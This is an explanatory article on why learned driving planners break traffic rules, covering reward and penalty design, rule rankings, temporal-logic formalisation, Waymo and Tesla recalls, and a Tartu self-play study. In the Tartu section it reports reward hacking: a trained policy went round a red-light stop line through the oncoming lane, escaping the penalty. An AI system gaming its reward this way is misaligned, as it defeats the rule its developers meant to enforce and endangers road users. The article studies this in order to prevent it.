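# Why learned driving planners break the rules they were built to respect, and how to stop them

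## What a learned planner does and how it can come to break a rule

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human at the wheel. Its planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed. A learned planner does this with a policy, which is a function (usually a neural network) that maps what the vehicle observes to what it does next. Developers train the policy on recordings of human driving or by trial and error in simulation. The training has to favour both making progress and obeying the rules of the road, and these aims can conflict. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and then set off again to avoid being in the way, according to its filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report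 25E084*, 2025).

### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical driving system as a pipeline of four modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and marks where the vehicle can drive. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning produces a trajectory, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. When a car approaches a traffic light that has just turned red, perception must detect the light, its colour and the stop line, prediction must estimate what the crossing traffic will do, planning must produce a trajectory that stops the car before the line, and control must brake accordingly.

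*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides planning into three levels: path planning finds the way from origin to destination, behaviour planning picks a manoeuvre such as stopping, and motion planning works out a smooth trajectory that the vehicle can physically follow. In modular systems, engineers have mostly written the path planner as rules. Such rules often adapt poorly to the variety of real roads, which is why researchers are interested in learned planners.

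A learned policy can replace a short or a long stretch of this pipeline. The one trained in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) starts after perception. It takes in the positions and speeds of objects and the lines on a map, and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. Other policies take in camera images and output a trajectory. People call many of these systems "end-to-end", a term that *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as overloaded, since some of them keep recognisable modules that are merely trained together for the final driving behaviour.

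Waymo's own system is somewhere in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two encoders, one for fast sensor fusion and one for slower reasoning about unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the vehicle. A separate onboard layer, of a kind called a shield or safety filter, then checks those trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this check "non-negotiable". Companies disagree about how much of the system should be one network. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, who has a commercial interest in the argument, warned that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks.

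### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines the usual terms. The state s holds the position, speed and heading of each vehicle. Given s, the policy π selects an action a = π(s), often an acceleration and a steering angle. The simulator then computes the next state and returns a numerical reward r(s, a). The goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time.

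The Tartu simulator runs through this loop every 0.1 seconds. Copies of the same policy drive all the moving vehicles (self-play), and each copy observes the nearest 63 objects and 200 road elements within 100 metres. A vehicle earns a reward of 0.25 for reaching a waypoint on its route and a tiny reward for each step in which it moves along the road at 2.5 metres per second or more. It loses reward for collisions, harsh acceleration and crossing the stop line at a red light. The simulator draws each vehicle's red-light penalty at random between 0 and 1 so that the traffic includes careful and careless drivers. The learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions with better outcomes more likely. One of the two Tartu models trained on 57 years' worth of driving, and the other on 630.

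What training maximises is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, and most methods discount the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting generally encourages a policy to reach its goal sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

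Discounting over two steps hardly matters, but a red light lasts longer than that. Suppose γ is 0.99 per step, and a car with the Tartu rewards is waiting at a red light with its last waypoint just beyond the line. Waiting ten seconds, or 100 steps, reduces the 0.25 reward for reaching the waypoint to about 0.09. Crossing immediately earns the full 0.25 minus the penalty. If we ignore the smaller terms, running the light gives a higher return whenever the penalty is below about 0.16.

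Some developers therefore drop the discount. In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) set γ to 1 for a policy that later drove two real vehicles for 17.3 km around a test track without human intervention. They did this to prevent "hasty agent behavior" and accepted that training would be harder. Without a discount, waiting doesn't reduce the planner's total reward, as long as the reward still comes.

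Dropping the reward for progress does not work. *DriveMind* (2025) compares reward designs and reports that policies trained on penalties alone converge to speeds near zero, because a stationary car incurs no penalties. Steinecker and colleagues guarded against this outcome. Every positive term in their step-by-step reward is proportional to progress along the route, a vehicle that stops short of the goal gets no reward for stopping, and the penalties start mild and reach full strength only after the first 2% of training. A progress reward is therefore hard to do without, even though it also gives the planner an incentive to run red lights.

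### Learning from recordings

Imitation learning needs no reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers collect a dataset of expert driving, choose a network and a loss that measures how far the network's output is from what the expert did, and minimise that loss (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) traces this approach to driving back to ALVINN, an early neural network that mapped camera images directly to steering commands.

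A cloned policy has to stop at a red light by reproducing how a human driver braked there. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) explains why this goes wrong. Its model predicts the next five seconds of driving as 50 small displacements, and training averages the error over all the recorded frames, most of which show a car cruising at nearly constant speed. If hard braking makes up 2% of the frames, it contributes a similarly small share of the training signal, although failing to brake is far more dangerous than a small error while cruising. The recording also shows that the car slowed down, but doesn't state that the light was the reason.

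They tried to fix this by giving braking and starting more weight in the loss and by having the network also output the state of the light and the stop line. The rate at which predicted trajectories overshot the line at red fell modestly, from 7.3% to 6.8%, but false stops at green rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. The test only compared predictions with recordings, so the model's driving never affected the situations it faced next.

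This last point matters because of covariate shift. When a cloned policy makes a small mistake, it puts the vehicle in a position that the human drivers rarely or never got into, where the policy has little training data to guide it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that demonstrators are often imperfect, so even flawless copying reproduces their faults. A policy cloned from drivers who roll through stop signs will do the same. In this way, it can learn a progress objective from the recordings even though nobody gave it one.

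Developers mix these methods. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers. It now also trains with reinforcement learning in simulation and with corrected versions of its own vehicles' poorer driving.

### Hard constraints and penalties

A hard constraint is a condition meant to hold in every case, however much progress the vehicle loses by meeting it. A penalty is an amount that training subtracts from the reward when the vehicle breaks a rule, and other rewards can outweigh it. Stopping at a red light is a hard constraint under the traffic code, but the Tartu simulator applies a penalty for running one.

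*Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) compares constrained training with training under a fixed penalty. Let f(x) be the quantity that training should minimise, such as lost time, and g(x) the amount of rule-breaking. The constrained problem is to minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε, where ε is the level of rule-breaking that the requirement allows. The fixed-penalty problem is to minimise f(x) + c·g(x), which replaces ε with a weight c that sets how much rule-breaking counts relative to lost time. An engineer who lowers c relaxes the requirement, just as one who raises ε does, but the change looks like routine tuning, and there is no stated limit to check the result against.

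Sometimes no value of c gives the correct answer. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε somewhere between 0 and 1. In driving terms, x could be how boldly the car drives, cos x the time it loses and sin x the risk it takes. The correct answer is x = arcsin ε, which is as bold as the limit permits. The penalised version minimises cos x + c·sin x, which is an arch over this range, so its lowest point always lies at one end. If c is below 1, the answer is π/2, and the car drives as boldly as possible and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the answer is 0, and the car takes no risk but loses as much time as possible. Some value of c may work for the trade-offs of a real planner, but finding out would mean solving the constrained problem first.

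Penalties that start only once the limit is exceeded work better in theory. But according to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties of this kind generally match the constraint exactly only as the coefficient grows towards infinity, and large coefficients make training noisy and the resulting behaviour overcautious.

Penalties are still appropriate for some goals. *VLMPlanner* (2025) describes motion planning as a balance of safety, comfort, efficiency and progress, and comfort does belong in such a balance, because a harsh stop is acceptable if it avoids a crash. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences of this sort and constraints for requirements that must always be met. They also concede that a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new data. A planner trained with "stop at red" as a constraint may therefore still run a red light on the road, which is one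 reason to check its output while it drives.

### Four causes of a violation

A badly chosen penalty is only one way for a planner to end up on the wrong side of a stop line.

A planner may break a rule because the rule is missing or badly written. For example, if developers never included a rule about trams, the car might drive past a tram's open doors. The Tartu policy had both problems. Its reward had no penalty for running stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from yield signs, and the policy often ran them on the CARLA simulator's benchmark routes. The researchers watched 117 of these violations. In 62%, no other vehicle was relevant, and in 14%, the policy failed to stop and created danger. In the rest, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The reward did penalise running red lights, but only when the car crossed a line spanning the lane that enters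 the junction. In about 16% of 110 red-light violations, the car went round this line through the oncoming lane. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well on the reward as written but defeats its purpose. Most of the other red-light violations seem to come from a difference in definitions, since CARLA also counts a violation if the light turns red after the car has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the junction.

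In a priority error, the planner follows a lower-ranked aim instead of a higher-ranked rule that applies. For instance, a car waiting at a red light rolls over the line to make room for a van behind it. The school bus recall involved this kind of error, and Waymo's remedy was to stop the software from ranking "do not impede other vehicles" above staying stopped for the bus. The recall report does not specify whether training or hand-written code produced the faulty ranking, so it is evidence about a deployed planner but not necessarily a learned one.

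Sometimes the planner has the right rule in the right place but does not recognise a situation where it applies. For example, low sun can wash out a traffic light, so the car treats the junction as one without signals. Sudhakar and colleagues tried to address this kind of failure by supplying missing information about lights and stop lines.

Finally, the fallback may give the wrong answer. A fallback is a simpler planner, a manoeuvre or a human adviser that takes over when the main planner is unsure. For example, a car that cannot interpret a road worker's gestures might hand over to a plain lane-following program, which drives into the roadworks. A similar failure happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, according to preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport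 accidents. A Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past.

Each cause needs a different repair. If a rule is missing or has a gap, someone has to write the rule or close the gap. If the planner gets its priorities wrong, it needs a new ranking or a new training objective, and more pictures of red lights will not help if it already detects them. If recognition fails, the sensors, data and perception need work. A heavier penalty does little in that case, because the policy cannot connect the penalty to anything it observes. If a fallback gives a wrong answer, the repair may be a better question, better-trained staff or a rule that the vehicle stays put while in doubt.

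To a bystander, all of these look like a car passing a bus with its stop arm out. Waymo had finished updating the recalled vehicles by 17 November 2025, two months before the Austin incident, and no change of ranking could have corrected the remote assistant's mistake. Reports of passed buses continued. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The question is whether the software fix was effective, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Counting passed buses will not settle that, because either a failed repair or a second fault could cause them.

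Researchers with access to the policy itself can test why it breaks a rule, not just count how often it does. The Tartu group staged 63 encounters in which two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed. One vehicle was on the main road, and the other came from the side and faced a stop line. In 59% of the encounters, the vehicle on the main road gave way even though it had priority. The group then removed the stop lines from the policy's observations and ran the encounters again. Who yielded to whom changed in one of the 63. A policy that had weighed the stop line against its own progress should have driven differently without the line, so it is more likely that training never taught the policy what the line meant.

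## Ranking the traffic rules and writing them so that training can check them

Before a policy can learn to obey a stop line, its developers have to decide which other rules, if any, may override the rule to stop there, and to define stopping precisely enough for a program to check. Traffic codes help only partly with either task, because legislators wrote them for people, who can work out that they may steer round a fallen tree.

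### Putting the rules in order

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, assume that a car will sometimes have to break a rule, so its developers should specify which violation is least bad. They define a rule as a function r that takes a complete outcome x (the paths of the car and of everyone around it) and returns a number. If r(x) = 0, the outcome complies with the rule, and higher numbers mean worse violations. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. The team worked at nuTonomy, a driverless car company, and used rulebooks on its vehicles.

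How a rule measures violations matters once the car has to break it. If a speed-limit rule returns 1 for any speeding, a car that is already over the limit gains nothing by slowing down. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit instead. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash will still brake.

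Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. When the rules form a single ranked list, this is lexicographic (dictionary) order. The planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and prefers the one that violates it less, regardless of the lower rules. If they tie, it compares them on the next rule.

Suppose a truck has parked in a car's lane, and the only way past is across a solid line into the oncoming lane. The car could wait, pull out in front of an oncoming vehicle, or let that vehicle go by and then pull out. With made-up numbers for the next minute, the outcomes might look like this:

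| Option | Seconds missing from a safe gap | Still blocked after a minute | Seconds over the line | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the truck | 0 | yes | 0 | 60 |
| Pull out in front of the oncoming vehicle | 1.5 | no | 4 | 3 |
| Let it pass, then pull out | 0 | no | 4 | 12 |

Any sensible rulebook ranks keeping a safe gap first, so the car must not pull out in front of the oncoming vehicle. If staying behind the solid line ranks above escaping the blockage, the car waits behind the truck until the truck leaves. If the order is reversed, the car lets the oncoming vehicle pass and then crosses the line. Avoiding delay ranks last, so it only decides between outcomes that tie on every other rule.

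A weighted sum of the same quantities can favor the unsafe option. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for each second missing from the gap and 1 point for each second over the line or of delay. Pulling out early totals 15 + 4 + 3 = 22 points and letting the other vehicle pass totals 4 + 12 = 16, so the car correctly waits. But if traffic is heavier and a safe gap only comes after 25 seconds, waiting totals 4 + 25 = 29 points, and the car pulls out into the path of the oncoming vehicle. Under lexicographic order, it would wait for a safe gap however long that took.

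Censi and colleagues tested a similar choice on the planner of nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle in the way. When staying in the lane ranked above keeping a distance from the obstacle, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle. When they swapped the two rules, which required no tuning of weights, the path crossed the lane boundary to leave more room.

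A drawback of lexicographic order is that the smallest difference on a high-ranked rule overrides everything below it. If the top rule measured the raw probability of a collision, the planner would always wait behind the truck rather than pass it, because driving in the oncoming lane is never perfectly safe. Each rule therefore needs a threshold at which it counts as satisfied. Censi and colleagues define the violation of the distance rule as max(0, C₀ − l), where l is the sideways distance to the obstacle and C₀ is the distance considered sufficient. Plans that keep at least C₀ from the obstacle tie on this rule, so lower-ranked rules can decide between them.

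If getting past a blockage ranks above not crossing a solid line, the car may also pass a stopped school bus, since the bus blocks the lane too. The rulebook then needs an even higher-ranked rule that keeps the car stopped for the bus. Waymo issued a recall in 2025 for this type of error.

Censi and colleagues show that a rule added later is guaranteed to preserve the existing preferences only if it goes at the bottom of the ranking. A forgotten rule about trams or school buses belongs near the top, so developers who add one must recheck choices they had already tested. NuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups.

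NuTonomy's planner searched through many paths and compared them, which made it easy to apply a ranking of the rules. A neural network that just outputs a steering angle doesn't compare paths, so its developers have to apply the ranking during training or in a check on the network's output.

### Breaking a rule on purpose

Censi and colleagues argue that, after a public debate, national regulations should set the rankings that concern safety and liability, instead of leaving them to engineers. But companies have made many of these choices themselves.

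Waymo has chosen between two conflicting rules for a car stuck behind a delivery truck. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, pointed out that drivers should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either. A human driver would go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same. The company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which Ludwick called necessary for operating at scale in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive.

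A video from San Francisco shows an example of that disruption. In *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, Herger (2026) reports that 23 Waymo vehicles lined up behind a van that had apparently double-parked, and he blames the double solid line. This is one blogger's reading of a video, but if it is right, the cars do not always make the exception that Ludwick described.

Another argument for driving like a human is that other people can predict it. Waymo's David Margines made this argument in SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), and said that driving more like humans had also made the cars safer. SFist had not seen the data. Waymo also reports 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers have, but that figure covers all of its driving, so we can't tell from it what effect assertiveness had.

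Simulation gives some independent support. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that policies trained only by self-play can learn conventions that work well but are incompatible with how people drive. The Tartu policy gives way to side roads while driving on the main road, which is a plausible example. Cornelisse and colleagues address this by adding a little human driving data. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, infer the unwritten rules from recordings, although rules inferred this way can include people's bad habits.

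The case for strict compliance is easiest to see in Tesla's "rolling stop". In October 2020 Tesla gave some users of FSD Beta, its driver-assistance software, a function that let the car cross an all-way stop (a junction with stop signs on every approach) at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted, seven conditions had to hold:

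- the function was on in the car's settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise, the car came to a full stop. Tesla had in effect ranked the stop sign below progress whenever the junction looked empty.

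NHTSA met Tesla about the function on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the function through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, said "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). This is weak evidence of safety, because Tesla did not report how often cars had rolled through stop signs, and human drivers were supposed to be supervising them.

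The conditions about cars, pedestrians, cyclists and visibility also depend on the car perceiving its surroundings correctly. If the car misses a cyclist behind a hedge, a full stop gives it another second or two to detect them, and a rolling stop removes that extra time precisely when perception has failed.

In January 2023, NHTSA raised concerns about FSD Beta in four kinds of road environment and asked Tesla to issue another recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that this recall covered 362,758 vehicles and that the examples again included cars not coming to a complete stop.

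The truck and the stop sign are different cases, though people often argue about them together. Behind the truck, two traffic rules conflict, and the car has to break one of them. At an empty all-way stop, the only reason to break the rule is to save time. A ranking can therefore put the rule against obstruction above the rule against crossing a solid line, while keeping every traffic rule above progress. Police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo in September 2025 for an illegal U-turn, which has no obvious excuse by this standard. Waymo would not discuss specific incidents with Bindley, but said that its cars are meant to come to a full stop at stop signs.

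An exception that lets a car cross the center line to pass a truck should also require the car to see room to return before it pulls out. In June 2026, a driver in heavy World Cup traffic filmed a Waymo stopped to the left of a double yellow line, facing oncoming vehicles, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane amid World Cup traffic* (2026). The Waymo then cut in front of the driver to get back into its lane. The report doesn't explain why it had crossed.

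### Turning a rule into a formula

Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap before moving off. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) restates this as a condition over time, that a vehicle at a stop sign should always stop at the junction until there is a safe gap. Conditions that use "always" and "until" can be written in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about sequences of events.

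The simplest member of the family, linear temporal logic, has no way to express a duration. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, therefore used metric temporal logic, which attaches time limits to its operators, for the German junction rules. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends this to quantities that vary continuously, such as speed. A simple STL formula for stopping at a line is:

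G( cross → O[0,5]( v ≤ 0.1 ∧ d ≤ 2 ) )

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second, and d is the distance in metres from its front bumper to the line. "Cross" is true at the moment the bumper reaches the line. G means "always", O[0,5] means "at least once in the last five seconds", the arrow means "implies" and ∧ means "and". In words, whenever the car crosses the line, it must have been standing still within two metres of the line at some point in the previous five seconds.

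STL can also measure by how much a drive satisfies or breaks the formula. It replaces each inequality with a margin, so v ≤ 0.1 becomes 0.1 − v. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "at least once" takes the largest over the time window, and "always" takes the smallest over the whole drive. A car that rolls over the line at a steady 5.6 mph, or 2.5 metres per second, scores −2.4. One that slows to 0.5 metres per second scores −0.4, and one that stops a metre before the line scores 0.1. Training can use these scores to tell a near-stop from no attempt at all. (Speeds and distances have different units, so developers should put the margins on a common scale first.)

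The formula fixes details that the Highway Code leaves open. A careful driver who stops at the line and then creeps forward for eight seconds to see past a hedge would fail it, because the stop falls outside the five-second window. The formula also omits the second half of Rule 171, waiting for a safe gap, which is harder to check. Sisask and colleagues, who ran the Tartu study, report that they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line.

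Rules also have exceptions, which *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) handles by splitting each rule into a premise and a conclusion and putting the exceptions in the premise. If a police officer can wave the car through, for example, the premise changes from "cross" to "cross and no officer is waving the car on". Maierhofer and colleagues drew on the traffic code, court decisions and lawyers' advice, and checked their formulas on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. But they left out police signals, pedestrians, cyclists and buses, and assumed a clear view of the junction. These omissions matter on real streets. According to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo's November 2026 recall partly concerned junctions where people direct traffic by hand.

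When a formula refers to the past, the policy also needs information about the past, either from memory or from an extra input such as the time since the car last stopped. The current state alone doesn't show whether a car moving at one metre per second just before the stop line is arriving and should brake, or is setting off after a proper stop.

Once the formula exists, training can use it to compute a cost. Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff did this for motorway driving in *Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization*, with three rules on safe distance, needless hard braking and speed limits. The simulator added a cost of 1 for each 0.04-second step in which the car broke any of them. Training did not converge when they set the permitted total cost to zero, so they allowed some violations.

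### The Tartu study

Sisask and colleagues used a simpler test for red lights, and their policy learned to get around it. They were trying to reproduce Gigaflow, the simulator that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues used to train a policy on 1.6 billion km of self-play in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Sisask's group, in Tartu, eventually wants to use its policy in a real car there, so it trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes.

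The simulator varies most of the other reward weights in the same way as the red-light penalty and shows them to the policy, so one network can drive in many styles. For the benchmark tests, the researchers set the weights to their highest values, which gives these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 |
| Moving along the road at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.00025 per step |
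| Hitting a vehicle or the road border at speed v (in m/s) | −(1 + 0.1v) |
| Touching the stop line of a red light | −1 |
| Braking, accelerating or cornering harder than 3 m/s² | −0.01 per step |
| Pointing the wrong way along the road | up to about −0.025 per step |
| Driving off the lane's centre | about −0.0025 per step for each metre |
| Crossing the line at a stop or give-way sign | 0 |

The zero in the last row was deliberate. The map doesn't distinguish stop lines from give-way lines, so the researchers treated them all as give-way lines because give-way signs are much more common in Tartu than stop signs. Maierhofer and colleagues give the two signs separate codes.

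The group trained two networks, each for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. The Deep Sets model condenses all its observations into a summary and has a memory. The Transformer can relate each observed object to every other, but its input covers only the present moment. Both have about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's policy.

They then ran both on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator. CARLA's driving score combines the share of the route that a car completes with a factor that shrinks at each infraction, and 100 is a perfect result. The last two columns are infraction rates:

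| Routes | Model | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Red lights | Stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Deep Sets | 30 | 56 | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| | Transformer | 29 | 84 | 2.20 | 0.73 |
| | Gigaflow | 93 | 97 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| LAV | Deep Sets | 27 | 52 | 1.12 | 1.91 |
| | Transformer | 17 | 80 | 3.66 | 2.13 |
| | Gigaflow | 99 | 99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | Deep Sets | 18 | 36 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
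| | Transformer | 23 | 67 | 2.82 | 0.64 |
| | Gigaflow | 92 | 99 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Gigaflow is far ahead everywhere. Between the two Tartu models, the Transformer always gets further along the route but runs red lights at a higher rate. On the Leaderboard routes, these differences cancel out, and the driving scores are almost identical. The score alone doesn't show that one model often fails to arrive and the other often runs red lights.

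All 110 red-light violations were by the Transformer. In about 84% of them, the light turned red after the car had crossed the line, which only CARLA counts as a violation. The other 16% were the detours through the oncoming lane.

If these estimates are right, the training rule for red lights would have penalised none of the 110 cases. A heavier penalty for touching the line would not have prevented them, because these cars never touched it while the light was red. The detour through the oncoming lane drew only small penalties. If the simulator compares the car's heading with the direction of the oncoming lane, the penalty for a second of driving the wrong way is about 0.25, a quarter of the red-light penalty.

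The explanation for the 84% is less certain, because Gigaflow hardly ever ran a red light even though, as far as Sisask and colleagues know, it treated traffic lights in much the same way. Gigaflow's policy was larger and had trained on CARLA's style of map, and either difference could account for some of the gap. The Tartu reward's treatment of yellow lights may also contribute. The German rules in Maierhofer and colleagues' paper require drivers to wait at yellow, but the Tartu reward doesn't penalize crossing at yellow, so training gave the Tartu policy little incentive to stop before the light turned red.

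In most of the 117 stop-sign violations, no other vehicle mattered and the policy rolled through much as Tesla's cars did, but 14% of them created danger. A policy left to decide when a stop is necessary therefore sometimes decides wrongly, and a strict rule would cover those cases. The 14% is a share of the violations, so it doesn't measure how often the policy misjudged a junction overall. Two of the Transformer's 15 collisions with other vehicles happened because it did not yield at a four-way stop.

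The Transformer also learned to follow other traffic rules without a specific reward, but unevenly. In 128 staged turns that began in the wrong lane, it failed to change lanes in time only once. It stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing in 39% of 64 cases. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the person in 71% and cut in front in 15%. A likely reason for the difference is that turning from the wrong lane risks a collision, which the reward penalises, while stopping for someone on the pavement only delays the car.

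### Checks that would have caught the loophole

The easiest way to check a training rule, which needs no trained policy, is to script a few short drives, agree from the traffic code which are legal, and run the rule on each. For a red light, one car should stop before the line, another should drive straight over it, and a third should go round it through the oncoming lane. The Tartu rule would have missed the third car's violation. A fourth car should cross on green just before the light changes, so that the team has to decide whether it agrees with CARLA's definition.

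Scripted drives only cover tricks that somebody has thought of, so it helps to search the map too. For every junction with lights, a program can treat the road edges and red stop lines as walls and look for a drivable path from the approach road into the junction. Any path it finds is a loophole. On the Tartu map, it would have found one wherever the stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction.

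Lengthening the line across the whole road would be a poor fix, because cars leaving the junction would cross it too. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. The penalty should apply only when the car enters, or it will also punish a car that entered on green and is still waiting to turn left when the light turns red. In temporal logic, the repaired rule is G( enter → ¬red ), where "enter" is true when the car moves into the junction from any lane, ¬ means "not" and "red" refers to the light for the road it came from. Maierhofer and colleagues label the pieces of lane inside a junction separately, which lets a program evaluate "enter".

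During training, people can score the same drives with a second rule written by someone else and watch the drives on which the two rules disagree. CARLA's rule eventually served as this second rule, and the disagreements would have included all 110 red-light violations. Running the comparison after the first day of training instead of the last would have shown cars in the oncoming lane while there was still time to change the reward.

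## Setting the reward so that breaking a rule never pays

Even when a training rule has no loopholes, developers have to decide how large the penalty for breaking it should be. The penalty only subtracts from the reward, so training pushes the policy to break the rule whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

### The price of a red light

Suppose a car is stopped at a light that will stay red for another 300 steps, with a reward of 100 points on the far side and a discount factor of 0.999 per step. If the car waits, the reward is worth 100 × 0.999³⁰⁰ = 74.1 points. Suppose the simulator detects only half of all red-light violations and subtracts 50 points for each one it detects. Running the light immediately is then worth 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 75 points on average, so training favours running it. With a penalty of 60 points, running the light is worth 70 points on average,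 so training favours waiting.

In general, running the light pays when

q·c < R(1 − γⁿ)

Here c is the penalty, q the share of violations that the simulator detects, R the reward beyond the light, γ the discount factor and n the length of the wait in steps. The left side is the average price of a violation, and the right side is what the car loses by waiting. With R = 100 and γ = 0.999, waiting pays only if the penalty exceeds these values:

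| Wait (steps) | Reward left after waiting | All violations detected | Half detected | A quarter detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5 | 9.5 | 19 | 38 |
| 300 | 74.1 | 26 | 52 | 104 |
| 600 | 54.9 | 45 | 90 | 181 |
| 1,200 | 30.1 | 70 | 140 | 280 |

If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, 300 steps take half a minute. If the simulator detects half of violations, a penalty of 60 is enough for that wait but too small for a light that stays red for a minute. A policy could therefore learn to run red lights after its developers moved training to a town with longer red phases, even though they had not changed the reward. No penalty is large enough when the simulator doesn't detect the violation at all, as with the Tartu cars that drove around the stop line.

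Doubt about the light's colour also lowers the average penalty for running it. If low sun leaves only a probability d that the light is red, that average is d·q·c. With a penalty of 60 and half of violations detected, waiting earns more reward than running the light only when d is above 86%. A penalty of 200 lowers this threshold to 26%, but the car will also stop at many lights that are probably green.

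Removing the discount removes the penalty for waiting in this example, but many rewards penalize time directly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes one such planner, LeTS-Drive, which has no discount but loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second. It would lose 30 points by waiting half a minute at a red light.

Developers can also end the simulated drive when the simulator detects a violation, so that the car earns no reward beyond the light. In the example, running the light at once would then be worth only 50 points even with no penalty, compared with 74.1 for waiting, because half of the drives would end at the line. If the wait is longer than about 690 steps, running the light is again worth more than waiting.

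### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning. They studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. The results are history by now, but the eight checks that they developed need no trained policy or only a glance at one, and they apply to any reward:

| Question to ask of the reward | Result or example |
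|---|---|
| Does it pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of the 19 papers had such a reward |
| Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards gave a crash a higher return than staying parked |
| How much crash risk does it accept? | All 9 accepted more than the risk of a drunk teenage driver |
| Does a trained policy have a bad habit that the reward pays for? | A racing policy always kept to the middle of the track |
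| Does it leave out something that matters? | Example: passengers' comfort |
| Does it count one outcome twice? | Example: separate terms for collisions and repair bills |
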